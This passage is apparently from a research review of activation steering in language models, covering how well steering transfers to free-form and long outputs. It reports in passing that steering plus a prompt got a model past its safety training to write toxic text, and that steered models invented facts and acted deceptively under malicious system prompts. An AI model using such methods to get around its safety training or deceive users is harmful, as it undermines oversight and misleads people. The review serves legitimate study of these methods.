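Researchers knew about the risk well before this audit. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, randomised which letter marked the matching answer in 40 datasets so that the vector would not simply encode "A" or "B". They measured steerability as the slope of the logit gap as steering strength increases from −1.5 to 1.5. A negative slope means the vector pushes the answer to that question in the wrong direction. In several datasets, almost half the questions had negative slopes, which a dataset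 average would hide.

Balancing the training data had removed the letter from the comparison, but part of the variation in the vector's effect still depended on which letter marked the matching answer. In one corrigibility dataset the vector worked better when B was the matching answer, and in a self-awareness dataset it worked better when A was. The letter affected how much steering changed the score, whereas the familiar bias towards option A affects the score before steering. In many datasets with "Yes" and "No" answers, the model was easier to steer towards one of the two words. These biases explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained in others.

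Tan and colleagues considered free replies the setting that matters, but used multiple-choice questions because they had no objective measure for free text. They relied on earlier reports that answers in the two formats usually agree, and that a reply opening with "A" or "B" generally goes on to match that option, though the second finding helps only when a reply opens with a letter.

Braun's follow-up on 36 two-option datasets partly explained the unreliable cases. Steering worked more consistently when the activation differences between individual training pairs pointed in similar directions, and when activations for answers matching the behaviour were further along the vector from those for opposite answers. He also built vectors from seven prompt formats. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so a good score doesn't show that a particular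 vector is the model's representation of the behaviour.

A vector may also track how much probability the model already gives an answer, rather than the answer's letter or meaning. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, argue that this is true of many apparent directions for correctness or safety. They built a vector from correct answers minus wrong ones and tested it in Gemma 3 4B on questions about social bias and safety. Steering gave more help to whichever answer the model already favoured, even when that answer was wrong. They scored the text of the answers, so a preference for letters can't explain this result.

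If a model is right about most test questions, a vector of this kind could raise its average score without tracking correctness. Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern with probes. They trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B using only pairs of wrong answers, with the model's own preference as the label. The probe then picked the correct answer to 78% of held-out science questions, compared with 50% for choosing the answer text with the highest average log-probability.

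This explanation may account for some of the questions that Tan and colleagues saw move the wrong way, but it doesn't explain everything. In Im and Li's corrigibility test, CAA lowered the probability of the matching letter on exactly the questions where the model already favoured it. The steering result also comes from one small model choosing among fixed answers, and the authors say they have not yet extended their experiments to a wider range of open-ended tasks.

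### Taking the options away

The corrigibility example from Pres and colleagues goes further than moving the answer letters, because it removes them. The system prompt told the model that it was not controllable and must never let a user change it. With the same steering vector applied in both formats, the model went against this instruction and agreed to a change only when the prompt listed the options.

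One possible cause is a preference for a letter. Another is that the options already include a corrigible sentence, which the model only has to repeat, whereas in a free reply it has to produce the first words of agreement itself. The example can't distinguish between these causes because it has only one prompt, with one sampled reply of at most 100 tokens in each format.

### What the model computes from

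Another approach is to check inside the model whether steering changes the information that later steps use. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, began with a task in which they knew exactly what such a change should do. They fine-tuned a 7B model to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. The state includes a bit that depends on the order of the moves. They then flipped the model's internal representation of this bit without changing the written text.

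If the model computes from that representation, it should apply the next move to the flipped bit. It did so 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for comparable edits in random directions. Changing the next move changed the result accordingly. An edit that only pushed the model towards a particular answer would not have had this effect.

They next examined function vectors, which are steering vectors built from the average output of a few attention heads while a model performs a task. One made Qwen2.5-7B turn verbs into the past tense, and another made Llama 3.1 8B translate English words into Spanish. The prompts contained ten worked examples with shuffled answers, so steering had to restore the task. For comparison, they copied in the activations from an unshuffled prompt at every remaining layer.

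Steering achieved 54% of that yardstick's effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but copying the correct activation at the steering layer alone achieved less than 2% in both. The steering vectors were 77 and 26 times the length of the typical natural difference between the shuffled and unshuffled prompts. When scaled down to that length, they also achieved less than 2%. So steering did not work by putting the model into the state it would normally be in at that layer.

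The vector's direction mattered in Llama, where other vectors of the same length had almost no effect or made results worse. In Qwen, a vector built for a different task worked at least as well as the past-tense vector (67% versus 54%), so part of Qwen's gain must have come from an effect that isn't specific to the past tense.

The test closest to the letter audit assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary output labels. Let g₀ be the change that steering makes to the score of label 0 minus the score of label 1 when label 0 is correct, and let g₁ be the change in the same difference when label 1 is correct. Then

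S = (g₀ − g₁) / 2 and T = (g₀ + g₁) / 2

S measures how much steering favours the correct answer, and T measures how much it favours the same label regardless of which is correct. A vector that always helped the correct answer would give a positive S and a T near zero. Shih and colleagues found an S of −0.32 and a T of −1.09 in Qwen, and an S of −0.25 and a T of 0.23 in Llama. In Qwen, steering favoured label 1 whichever label was correct. In Llama, it did almost nothing when label 0 was correct and favoured label 0 when it was wrong. Without steering, Qwen followed the assigned labels on 93% of pairs and Llama on 70%, so both could use the new labels reasonably well.

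These vectors therefore don't carry a general "correct answer" signal that the model can express through any label. The result is narrower than the NormBank audit in one respect, because function vectors encode word tasks, not traits such as honesty or refusal. The comparison with natural activations also used one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, so it would not have detected a natural state spread over several layers or tokens.

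A multiple-choice gain shows that the vector moved the score, but not why. The vector may have changed the model's judgement, pushed it towards a particular letter or boosted an answer it already preferred, and the mixture of these effects varies with the model, the dataset and the layer. Reassigning the letters can rule out a push towards a letter, but it can't show that the model will act on the judgement when it writes its own answer. The published refusal vector kept its effect when the letters were swapped, yet Gao and colleagues found no increase in refusals when the models replied freely.

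## Whether steering effects appear in free-form and long writing

The most direct test is to build a steering vector from option letters, fix its layer and strength, and then apply it while the model answers without options. If the vector changed the model's behaviour, the written replies should shift in the same direction as the option score. Two studies from 2026 ran this test on sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. The results vary by behaviour, and the studies appear to contradict each other on hallucination.

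### The same vectors with the options removed

*How Far Can You Steer?* (November 2026) covers Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each model and behaviour, the author picked the layer where steering had the largest effect on two-option questions. He then picked the strength that shifted the score most without lowering results on any of three multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning by more than three percentage points. He kept these settings fixed for free-form replies, because retuning them would have meant testing a different intervention.

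The frozen vectors held up well on questions with answer options. Across all the selected settings, they moved the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.125 on the questions used for tuning and 0.124 on new ones. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The hallucination vectors also worked on 150 two-option TruthfulQA questions that were not used to build them, moving the score the intended way in seven of eight combinations of model and direction.

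The free-form replies came from 24 prompts per behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol scored each reply from 0 to 4 and was not shown which model or setting had produced it.

| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy is the only behaviour that steering shifts as intended in both directions. Unfamiliar questions alone can't explain the hallucination result, because the same vectors worked on unfamiliar questions when TruthfulQA supplied the answer options.

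Written replies can also mix behaviours that a two-option question treats as alternatives, and a single option letter can't record that mix. Without steering, Llama 3.1 declined in one line when asked how to avoid paying taxes. When steered away from refusal, it first wrote that it couldn't provide that information and then listed four ways to reduce a tax bill. The author chose this example for its contrast, so it isn't typical.

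The averages in the table probably overstate the method's performance a little, because the author left out the 12 triplets in which a reply never ended. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, seven from its 24 prompts for steering away from refusal (29%) and five from its 24 for steering towards hallucination (21%). The author also didn't check the judge against human ratings.

Similarly, the frozen settings had stayed within the limit on lost capability on three multiple-choice tests, but accuracy fell by an average of 10 percentage points on school maths problems, where the model has to write out a solution. With only 64 problems, the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 settings.

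Gao and colleagues ran their comparison on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat, using the vectors published with CAA. They followed the original protocol and used a strength of 1 on options and 2 in free replies. The option column below gives the change in the log-probability of the matching letter relative to the other letter. The last column gives the change in the judges' score, on a 0–10 scale, with its 95% interval.

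| Behaviour | Model | Options | Free replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 7B | +2.82 | +0.29 (−0.65 to 1.24) |
| Hallucination | 13B | +3.81 | +2.72 (1.66 to 3.82) |
| Refusal | 7B | +2.80 | −0.36 (−0.96 to 0.04) |
| Refusal | 13B | +3.76 | +0.10 (−0.16 to 0.44) |
| Sycophancy | 7B | −0.29 | +1.74 (1.00 to 2.55) |
| Sycophancy | 13B | −0.66 | +0.49 (−0.04 to 1.13) |

In the 13B model, the hallucination and refusal vectors had nearly the same effect on option scores (3.81 and 3.76). In free replies, one raised the score by 2.72 points and the other by 0.10, a difference that could not have been predicted from the option scores.

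For sycophancy, the option test was wrong in the opposite direction. The score fell slightly in both models, but the 7B model's replies became clearly more sycophantic, so a developer who screened vectors by option score would have discarded this one. The original CAA experiments had already shown this pattern, in which the option score stayed flat while the written answers visibly changed.

The refusal result needs some caution because the test may have had little room to detect an effect. Scores from GPT-5.1, one of the three judges, showed an average change of 0.00 with an interval of zero width, as would be expected if the replies were already at one end of the scale with or without steering. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, the unsteered refusal score was 2.62 out of 4, which left plenty of room to rise, but steering towards refusal still didn't raise it.

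### Two results on hallucination

Gao and colleagues count hallucination as a case where the two formats agree, whereas *How Far Can You Steer?* found that steering in either direction made it worse. Both studies found more hallucination when they steered towards it, but they differ on the effect of steering away from it. The headline figures from Gao and colleagues cover only steering towards hallucination, so the agreement between formats shows that a vector can increase hallucination, whereas a developer would want to reduce it.

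Model size probably matters as well. The average effect over the two Llama 2 models is 1.60, but the rise is clear only in the 13B model, and the other study tested no model larger than 8B. The only model in both studies is Llama 2 7B Chat, for which Gao and colleagues found a change of 0.29, though the true change could easily be zero.

The studies also differ in their prompts, their scales and how they set the steering strength. Gao and colleagues doubled the strength for free-form replies, whereas the other study capped it according to how much damage the steering did. Gao and colleagues' scoring was better grounded, because they used three judges and checked the judges' scores against human ones.

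One plausible explanation for why hallucination rises when the model is steered in either direction is that any sizeable push disturbs its recall of facts. Steering away from hallucination would then add some errors through this disturbance, even if the direction itself prevented others. Generating free-form replies with matched random vectors would test this, but neither study generated replies with random vectors.

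### An earlier positive result

In 2025 Im and Li reported that steering carried over to open-ended generation in Llama 2 7B Chat. They made open-ended prompts by deleting the answer options from multiple-choice questions. They also rebuilt the vectors for this test, so it compares the same method across two formats, but not the same vectors.

GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 10, and the result for each behaviour is the rating under positive steering minus the rating under negative steering. The middle column shows the same difference for the option scores. One-boxing is a choice in Newcomb's problem, a decision puzzle.

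| Behaviour | Difference on options (percentage points) | Difference in free replies (rating points) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 64 | 0.40 |
| Corrigibility | 61 | 2.28 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 55 | 0.22 |
| Self-awareness | 50 | 0.76 |
| Survival instinct | 40 | 0.89 |
| Wealth seeking | 36 | 0.44 |
| One-boxing | 33 | 2.66 |

All seven differences in free replies are positive, which supports the optimists, but their sizes don't follow the option scores. One-boxing has the smallest difference on options and the largest in free replies. Refusal has the largest on options and one of the smallest in free replies. Steering strength may explain part of the mismatch, because Im and Li tuned it for each behaviour on options but fixed it at 1 for free replies.

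Subtracting the result of negative steering from that of positive steering also hides whether both directions work. The refusal vectors in *How Far Can You Steer?* would score 2.51 − 2.25 = 0.26 by this measure and look like a modest success, even though the models refused slightly less when steered towards refusal than without steering.

Which method worked better also depended on the format. On multiple-choice questions, the average difference beat a direction taken from a trained classifier, as in ITI, on all seven behaviours. In free-form replies, the classifier direction did better on three of them. For corrigibility, it moved the rating by 7.58 points, compared with 2.28 for the average difference, and 7.58 is close to the whole range of the scale.

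### Summaries

Summaries test steering differently because the text has to stay true to a source. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered summaries of chat dialogues, news articles and scientific papers, with limits of 50, 150 and 300 tokens. They tested 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Each steering vector came from 100 pairs of texts that differed mainly in one property, such as sentiment, so the vectors did not rely on multiple-choice option letters.

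Steering changed topic, sentiment and readability. When Llama 3.2 1B summarised news articles with a neutral prompt and no steering, the summaries had an average sentiment of −0.08, on a scale where 0 is neutral. Steering raised this to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2. A prompt asking for an optimistic summary produced 0.27.

The steered models invented facts that fitted the steering. For example, one article reported that Finnair had faced criticism on social media and had withdrawn its claim that it avoided Ukrainian airspace. With positive steering at a strength of 1.5, the model wrote that the airline had won praise for reassuring passengers. At higher strengths, the text degenerated into repeated words associated with the steering direction.

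Braun and colleagues counted contradictions of the source by hand in 25 summaries per setting. The 1B model produced 4 without steering, 10 when steered towards negative sentiment and 9 when steered towards positive sentiment, both at a strength of 1.5. Readability steering, which changes style more than content, produced 7 in one direction and 5 in the other. Llama 3.1 8B was more robust, with 1 contradiction unsteered and 3 or 4 under sentiment steering.

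The samples are small, but here too errors rose when steering in either direction, even though the vectors had nothing to do with truthfulness. That fits the idea that steering can reduce accuracy whatever its purpose. But this doesn't fully explain the errors, because many of the invented details matched the sentiment the researchers were steering towards, and a random disturbance wouldn't produce that.

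Prompting did almost no harm to the summaries. It gave weaker control than steering in small models but about the same control in larger ones, so there is much less reason to steer larger models. Combining the two worked best. In Gemma 3 12B, a suitable prompt plus steering at a strength of 0.5 shifted sentiment about as much as steering alone at 1.5. The combination also did more damage at high strengths, so its advantage is that it needs less steering.

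Another remedy is to steer only some tokens. Braun and colleagues skipped the addition at any token whose activation was already further along the steering direction than the average positive example. Text quality fell less, but the effect on the target property also shrank, so in practice this is another way of steering less.

Even a 300-token limit allows only a few paragraphs, so these results provide little evidence about steering in reports of several thousand words or about how long an effect lasts.

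### Emails and an author's style

If poor transfer came only from the option letters, vectors built from ordinary prose should work on other kinds of prose. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested this with 36 style traits, from formal tone to rhyme, in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models answered everyday questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee, once when told to show a trait and once when told to avoid it. Each trait's vector was the difference between the average activations for the two sets of responses, taken over every response token. The researchers tuned the layer and strength on the same kind of question, keeping the average coherence score to at least 75 out of 100.

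Subbiah and colleagues then applied the vectors to 125 summaries and 100 emails. Many traits became much weaker, more of them in summaries than in emails. Second-person narration and sections with headings transferred poorly in both models. They suggest that a strong style is less natural in summaries because summarising is an impersonal task. But tweet style, one of the least effective traits on the original questions, became much stronger in the new tasks.

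Some of these changes may come from the scoring. GPT-4.1 mini scored the original answers from 0 to 100, while GPT-4o scored the summaries and emails from −2 to 2 with a different rubric. A trait can look weaker because the second judge is stricter. The researchers acknowledge that their results depend on both the judge and the task, and the design doesn't separate the two effects. But a stricter judge wouldn't explain why some traits fell sharply while another rose.

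Real writing requests usually involve several traits at once, and steering several was harder than steering one. Adding a second vector lowered the average trait score by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and the method of combining the vectors. In Qwen, the method that kept the text most coherent also lost the most style. With four vectors, most methods either left no measurable trace of the requested traits or pushed the text away from them.

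*Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (Tran, Bao and Carpuat, September 2026) had more success with several vectors. In this study, a model rewrites a text in the style of a particular author, given a sample of that author's writing. The researchers first have a model paraphrase the sample so that one aspect changes to its opposite, for instance from figurative to literal. They then subtract the average activation of the paraphrase from that of the original to get a direction for that aspect. They do this for figurative language, tone, perspective and structure, with four paraphrases for each.

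These directions largely agree because they all come from the same author. But once the researchers removed their shared component, 60% of the pairs were partly opposed, so a plain average cancels some of what makes the author distinctive. On a development set of Reddit posts, plain averaging scored 0.442 for style similarity, less than the figurative-language direction alone (0.463). A weighted merge, which favours large components and directions that agree with the rest, scored 0.485.

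Tran and colleagues also choose the steering strength separately for every text. Their search rejects any output that starts repeating itself or reaches the length limit. It then looks for the strongest remaining setting, with a penalty for next-token probabilities that drift far from the unsteered ones. This makes the method more usable, but readers can learn little from the final scores about how often steering at a fixed strength would have ruined the text.

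In the long-form test, Qwen3 4B with this method scored 0.674 for similarity to the author's style, compared with 0.665 for the best single-direction steering method and 0.652 for the best structured prompt. The steered texts preserved the original meaning less well than those from the best prompt, with a similarity of 0.863 against 0.916. Showing the model the author's sample gave a much higher style score, but largely because the model copied the sample's wording.

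Those are small gains in style, with some loss of content. The steered long texts look much better in a comparison judged by GPT-4.1, which preferred them to the output of TinyStyler, a model trained for style transfer, in 94% of the cases that weren't ties. However, TinyStyler had cut the texts to about a third of their original length, which made it a weak baseline. Rewriting is also easier than writing from scratch, since the source already supplies the content and the order of the argument.

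### Where to record the vector

A natural response to the failures of vectors built from answer options is to build them from full written responses instead. This requires choosing the tokens at which to record activations. Im and Li used the last token of the response, as did Braun and colleagues. Subbiah and colleagues averaged over all the response tokens, as did Tran and colleagues. Another choice is the last token of the prompt.

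*Sweep Less, Steer More* compared all three positions in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. For each of five behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, the researchers had the model write one response under a system prompt that asked for the behaviour and another under a prompt that asked for its opposite. They removed the system prompt before recording at the two positions inside the response, so that the vector would come from the response text and not from the instruction. They kept it for the position before the response, where nothing else distinguishes the two cases.

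Their main interest was in choosing a layer without trying every one. They project each training activation onto the steering direction and measure how well the two groups separate:

d′ = | mean(P⁺) − mean(P⁻) | / √( ½ [ var(P⁺) + var(P⁻) ] )

P⁺ and P⁻ are the projected positions of the matching and opposite examples. If the group means are 2 units apart and the typical spread within a group is 0.65, d′ is about 3.1. A high value means the groups overlap little. Computing d′ takes almost no extra work, because the researcher has already recorded the activations to build the vector.

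When the model chose between options, steering only at the three layers with the highest d′ recovered a median of 97% of the best available improvement, with 15 test runs instead of 110. In free replies, the figure was between 90% and 100%, depending on where the researchers had recorded the vector. This method of choosing layers therefore carries over to free replies when the vector comes from written responses. However, these percentages are relative to the best improvement from any tested layer, so they could be high even for a behaviour that hardly responds to steering.

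For option questions with a high d′, an activation's position along the steering direction also helped predict whether steering would succeed on that question. In free replies, this prediction was inconsistent across behaviours, models and recording positions. A developer could use d′ to choose a layer, but not to decide which replies to steer.

The study of activation sources by Ye and colleagues gives firmer evidence on position. In free replies, vectors recorded just before an answer worked far better than those from finished answers. This changes the optimists' advice, because although written responses are a better source than option letters, the best time to record may be before the response begins.

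Refusal fits this account. The vectors built from answer options failed to increase it in both studies from 2026, and Im and Li's vectors, recorded at the end of written answers, barely changed it. But *Sweep Less, Steer More* cites earlier work that changed refusal in generated text with a vector contrasting harmful and harmless requests, recorded at the last token of the prompt. This suggests that refusal can be steered and that the other vectors failed because of how researchers built them. None of these studies compared the approaches on the same prompts, so this remains an inference.

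Subbiah and colleagues built their vectors from full responses by the same model, but steering still lost its effect on many traits when the task changed, so better recording can't fix everything. Matching the training text to the task apparently matters, as does matching the format. A developer would therefore need to build the vector from examples of the task itself, which makes steering somewhat less appealing as a method that needs little data and works everywhere.

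### Which behaviours survive

Behaviours that show in almost every sentence carry over best. Steering for sentiment, readability and topic still worked in summaries. In the study by Subbiah and colleagues, formal tone, informal tone, bullet points and step-by-step structure were among the traits that ranked in the ten most effective in both models. Sycophancy also fits this group because it is a general attitude towards the user. Adding a vector at every token suits such behaviours because each token is a chance to express them, and a few misses don't spoil the text.

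Traits that depend on particular places in the text did worse. Rhyme matters at the ends of lines, and a conditional sentence needs an "if" in one place and a consequence in another. These two traits were among the ten least effective in both models, along with screenplay and question-and-answer formats. Steering pushes the model the same way at every token, so it can't specify where a rhyme should fall. This doesn't explain some exceptions, such as emojis, which worked very well in Qwen but not in Llama.

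Improving accuracy is harder still. Steering can make a model more willing to invent things, but there is only weak evidence that these vectors make free-form replies more accurate. A constant direction can't supply facts such as which airline faced criticism or which country has the longest holidays. At best it could make the model more cautious or help it use what it already knows. ITI raised the share of true and informative answers on TruthfulQA, so such help is possible in brief replies.

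Behaviours that a model's training suppresses are a separate case. In the summaries, toxicity hardly changed until the steering strength exceeded about 2, and by then the text was collapsing into strings of insults. When the prompt also asked for toxic language, Llama 3.2 3B wrote clearly toxic summaries at moderate strengths without the text breaking down completely. A test of steering alone would have suggested that the safety training held, but adding an instruction to the prompt was enough to get past it.

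## Whether steering effects last through long outputs and conversations

Steering can fail in a long output in two ways. The behaviour can fade, so that a model steered towards honesty is evasive again by its tenth reply. The behaviour can also persist while the text becomes repetitive or nonsensical, or changes subject. A score for the trait alone can't separate these outcomes. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) steered verb tense and aspect in single sentences, and counted a success only if the sentence had the intended form and was not degenerate. They found that the strength, location and duration of steering all affected whether the text degenerated or changed topic.

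Tests of whether steering effects fade also differ in when the steering stops. Some researchers steer briefly to test whether the effect lasts after the steering stops, while others keep steering to the end. An effect that lasts only during steering is still useful, but it isn't evidence that a model carries on with a behaviour once it has started.

### Steering only the start of a reply

In October 2026 Zhu and Zhu published tests of brief steering, which they call prefix steering. They steered one or five tokens and compared the results with full steering, which continues for the whole reply. They used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. Of the five tasks, three concerned safety, sentiment and politeness, and two required the final answer to a maths problem either in a box or in plain text.

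The most detailed test, on OLMo 3 7B, varied the number of steered tokens. For each duration, it used the strength that gave the most control over harmful requests while keeping at least 80% of the model's unsteered score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Steering beyond a short prefix added only a little control and reduced accuracy further.

Refusal may be an easy case for lasting effects, because a reply that opens with an apology usually goes on to refuse. In one example, steering only the last token of a request for drug synthesis instructions leads the model to write "Sorry" and then refuse. The success with answer formats is better evidence of a lasting effect, because the answer comes only after the reasoning. Steering also beat prompting at producing plain-text answers, which probably go against the models' habit of boxing their answers.

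More strength can partly make up for less time. Suppose full steering adds a vector with strength λ at many positions. Zhu and Zhu derive the strength β that has roughly the same effect on an attention head when applied at just one of them:

β = λ × (attention on all the steered positions) / (attention on the one position)

If λ is 0.1 and the chosen token receives a twentieth of the attention that goes to all the steered tokens, β is 2. In their measurements, the predicted strength matched the head's output under full steering more closely than any other strength they tried. They didn't use the formula to set the strength in the behavioural tests, because imitating full steering closely could also reproduce its damage.

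Steering the whole output still gave stronger control than steering only the opening in several settings. The experiments also don't establish how the effect lasts after steering stops. The model may keep using the altered activations, or the first steered words may determine the kind of reply it goes on to write. Zhu and Zhu say that longer outputs and tasks that need control at several stages still need testing.

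### Steering at every paragraph break

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, looked for fading within long reasoning answers. Reasoning models often interrupt themselves with paragraphs that begin "Wait" or "But", and VERS steers them to continue instead. It gets its direction by editing text. One model describes an activation in words, including a prediction of what comes next. Vitenko replaces that prediction with one of an ordinary next step, and a second model turns both descriptions back into activations. The average difference, scaled to length 1, is the direction N. At each paragraph break in the reasoning, VERS applies

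h′ = h + α‖h‖N

where ‖h‖ is the length of the current activation. At α = 1, the added vector is as long as the activation itself.

The stability test used Qwen3-1.7B on 120 questions, mostly school maths word problems, with a limit of 6,144 tokens per answer. The table shows the share of paragraphs that began with doubt, by position in the answer.

| Paragraph | Unsteered | Steered | Random vector |
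|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 16.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| 6–10 | 41.8% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| 11–15 | 39.0% | 0.3% | 41.5% |
| 16–20 | 40.7% | 0.0% | 42.9% |
| 21–30 | 41.6% | 0.5% | 43.0% |
| 31–50 | 46.8% | 0.0% | 43.1% |

The steering effect didn't fade, and a random vector of the same length applied at the same places did almost nothing. The text didn't get worse either. Repetition fell over the course of the steered answers, and paragraphs stayed about the same length.

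The bottom rows probably include fewer steered answers, because steering makes answers shorter. On a similar set of questions, steering with the same direction cut the average length from about 2,160 tokens to 1,240. The count also covers only English markers. On the much harder competition problems, the steered model switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts, so an English word list would miss some expressions of doubt. Steering that keeps working can also keep lowering accuracy. Accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points on the full GSM8K test of word problems, but by 7.0 points on the competition problems, where more of the model's checks may have been necessary.

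Vitenko also measured whether earlier edits keep affecting new text through the model's stored results for past tokens. Vitenko ran each of 789 steered answers, 1.93 million tokens in all, through the model twice with the words held fixed, once with steering and once without. The probability of the token immediately after a steered break typically changed by a factor of about 800, while the probability of 99.1% of the other tokens changed by less than 20%.

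The stored edits therefore had little effect on most of the text. The remaining 0.9% is still about 22 tokens per answer, and a few tokens can decide whether a model checks its work. Holding the words fixed also removes any effect steered words have on later ones. If stored edits matter this little in general, the lasting effect of prefix steering probably comes mostly from the words it produces, although the two studies steered different tokens for different purposes.

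### Why steering every token can add up

Vitenko suggests that the edits may not accumulate because VERS steers only 3–5% of the tokens. The usual practice is to steer all of them, and the way attention works gives a reason to expect more trouble there. An attention head takes a weighted average of what it reads from earlier tokens. If its attention weights stay the same, adding αv to some of those tokens shifts the average by

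shift = s × αWv

where s is the share of the head's attention that falls on steered tokens, and W is the head's fixed conversion from a token's activation to what it passes on. Early in a reply most of the context is the unsteered prompt, so s might be 5%. After 2,000 steered tokens it might be 80%. The push through this head would then be sixteen times as large, with the steering strength unchanged, and each new token would still receive its own αv as well.

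Since s can't exceed 100%, this push is bounded as long as the attention weights don't change. The model's own text can add to the problem, because a phrase that has appeared twice is more likely to appear a third time, and every earlier reply in a conversation stays in the context. This could explain CAA's repetition loops in the 20-turn test on Qwen3-8B. However, only 36% of replies were fluent and on topic even at the start, which suggests that the steering was already too strong.

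One remedy is to make the steering weaker with every token. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, was trying to make Gemma 2 models solve maths problems step by step. The steering vector came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features. At a constant strength of 600, the 2B model collapsed into repeating "Since Since Since". Xie therefore set the strength at token t to

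αₜ = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

The parameters ω and k control how fast the steering strength falls. With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 3, the strength is 400 at the first steered token, 119 at the next, 50 at the third and about 3 at the ninth. After each addition, the method rescales the activation to its original length. Accuracy was lower when the strength fell more slowly, with k at 1 or 2, than with k at 3 or 4.

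In practice, this decaying schedule is close to prefix steering because it applies almost all of the steering to the first few tokens. The result also fits the idea that the opening words produce the effect. Steering raised the 2B model's accuracy on GSM8K from 5.8% to 18.9%, and starting the answer with the word "Since" raised it to 18.4%. Because the answers were short, the experiment shows how to avoid an early collapse but not whether decaying steering holds up over thousands of tokens. Zhu and Zhu compared prefix steering with linear and exponential decay on OLMo 3 7B. Some of the other schedules gave more control than prefix steering on some tasks, but none was consistently better at both control and accuracy.

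### Correcting only the tokens that need it

Weakening the steering over time makes sense if the opening determines what follows, but it leaves the model unprotected if a later turn pulls it back toward its original behaviour. Herbster and colleagues instead keep steering available throughout but apply it only to tokens that appear to need it. They worked with Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B.

The researchers used malicious system prompts to make the models misbehave. In the honesty tests, the model plays someone who made a specific mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the prompt tells it to deflect questions. In the compassion tests, the prompt makes it dismissive towards users in distress. For each trait, the researchers had the model answer 50 training questions under good and bad prompts, averaged the activations over each reply, and trained a linear classifier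 to separate the two groups. The classifier gives a unit vector v̂ and a boundary m. A token with activation h has position ρ = h·v̂ along this direction, and counts as misaligned if ρ is below m.

The three methods are:

- Fixed strength: h′ = h + αΔv̂ for every token, where Δ is the distance between the average good reply and the average bad one.
- Target: h′ = h + (s − ρ)v̂ if ρ < m, and no change otherwise. The target s is μ + ασ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the good replies' positions.
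- Mirror: h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂ if ρ < m, and no change otherwise. At α = 1, this reflects the token to the same distance on the other side of the boundary.

To illustrate the difference, suppose bad replies average 0, good replies average 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and the boundary is at 5. Let α be 1 for the fixed and mirror methods and 2 for the target method, which puts its target at 12.

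| Token's position | Fixed strength | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (clearly misaligned) | 11 | 12 | 9 |
| 4.5 (just below the boundary) | 14.5 | 12 | 5.5 |
| 8 (already fine) | 18 | 8 | 8 |

Fixed-strength steering pushes the token that was already fine to 18, well beyond the value for any normal good reply. The target method doesn't move that token but gives the borderline token a large push. The mirror method barely moves the borderline token, because the method's correction grows with a token's distance from the boundary.

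The actual settings were much stronger than in this example. For honesty on Llama, α was 4 for the fixed and mirror methods and 36 for the target method. An α of 36 is less extreme than it sounds because σ measures the spread of averages over whole replies, and these averages vary less than the values at single tokens.

In single replies, all three methods recovered much of the lost behaviour. Llama scored 93 out of 100 for honesty under the good prompt and 24 under the malicious one. With the malicious prompt still in place, fixed-strength steering raised the score to 75, the target method to 77, and the mirror method, the gentlest of the three, to 62.

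The mirror method did much less damage to the model's knowledge. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it kept Llama within about 3 points of its unsteered score of 82, while fixed-strength honesty steering lowered the score by about 13 points and the target method by about 16. The target method did badly because ordinary, harmless text in Llama often falls below the honesty boundary, so the method corrected tokens that had nothing wrong with them. On Qwen, the target method lost less than 1 point under honesty steering.

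### Five turns of questioning and ten of comfort

In Herbster and colleagues' conversation tests, one copy of the model played the assistant, with the malicious prompt and the steering, and an unsteered copy played the user. The honesty test had 20 five-turn scenarios, including one about an engineer who had published a secret access key and others about well-known scandals such as Volkswagen's emissions cheating. In each turn the user asked about another part of the failure and pressed harder if the assistant minimised it. The compassion test had 40 ten-turn conversations with a user in emotional distress.

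All three methods sustained the trait. On Llama, honesty stayed close, through all five turns, to the level of an assistant prompted to be honest, and compassion also lasted over ten turns.

The methods differed more in how repetitive their text was. The researchers measured how many sentences closely resembled one from an earlier turn, and how many four-word sequences had appeared before. Both figures rise in any conversation as the history grows, so unsteered conversations serve as the baseline. The mirror method stayed near that baseline in the honesty test and produced the least repetition in both tests. Fixed-strength steering produced the most, and the target method fell in between.

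In the honesty test, text stayed coherent under every method. In the compassion test, coherence declined over the ten turns under fixed-strength steering but not under the selective methods. Repetition within a single reply rose from about 4% to about 18% by turn nine under fixed-strength steering. It rose less under the target method and stayed steady only under the mirror method. Compassion scores alone would not have revealed this problem, because a reply that repeats the same comforting sentence can still count as compassionate.

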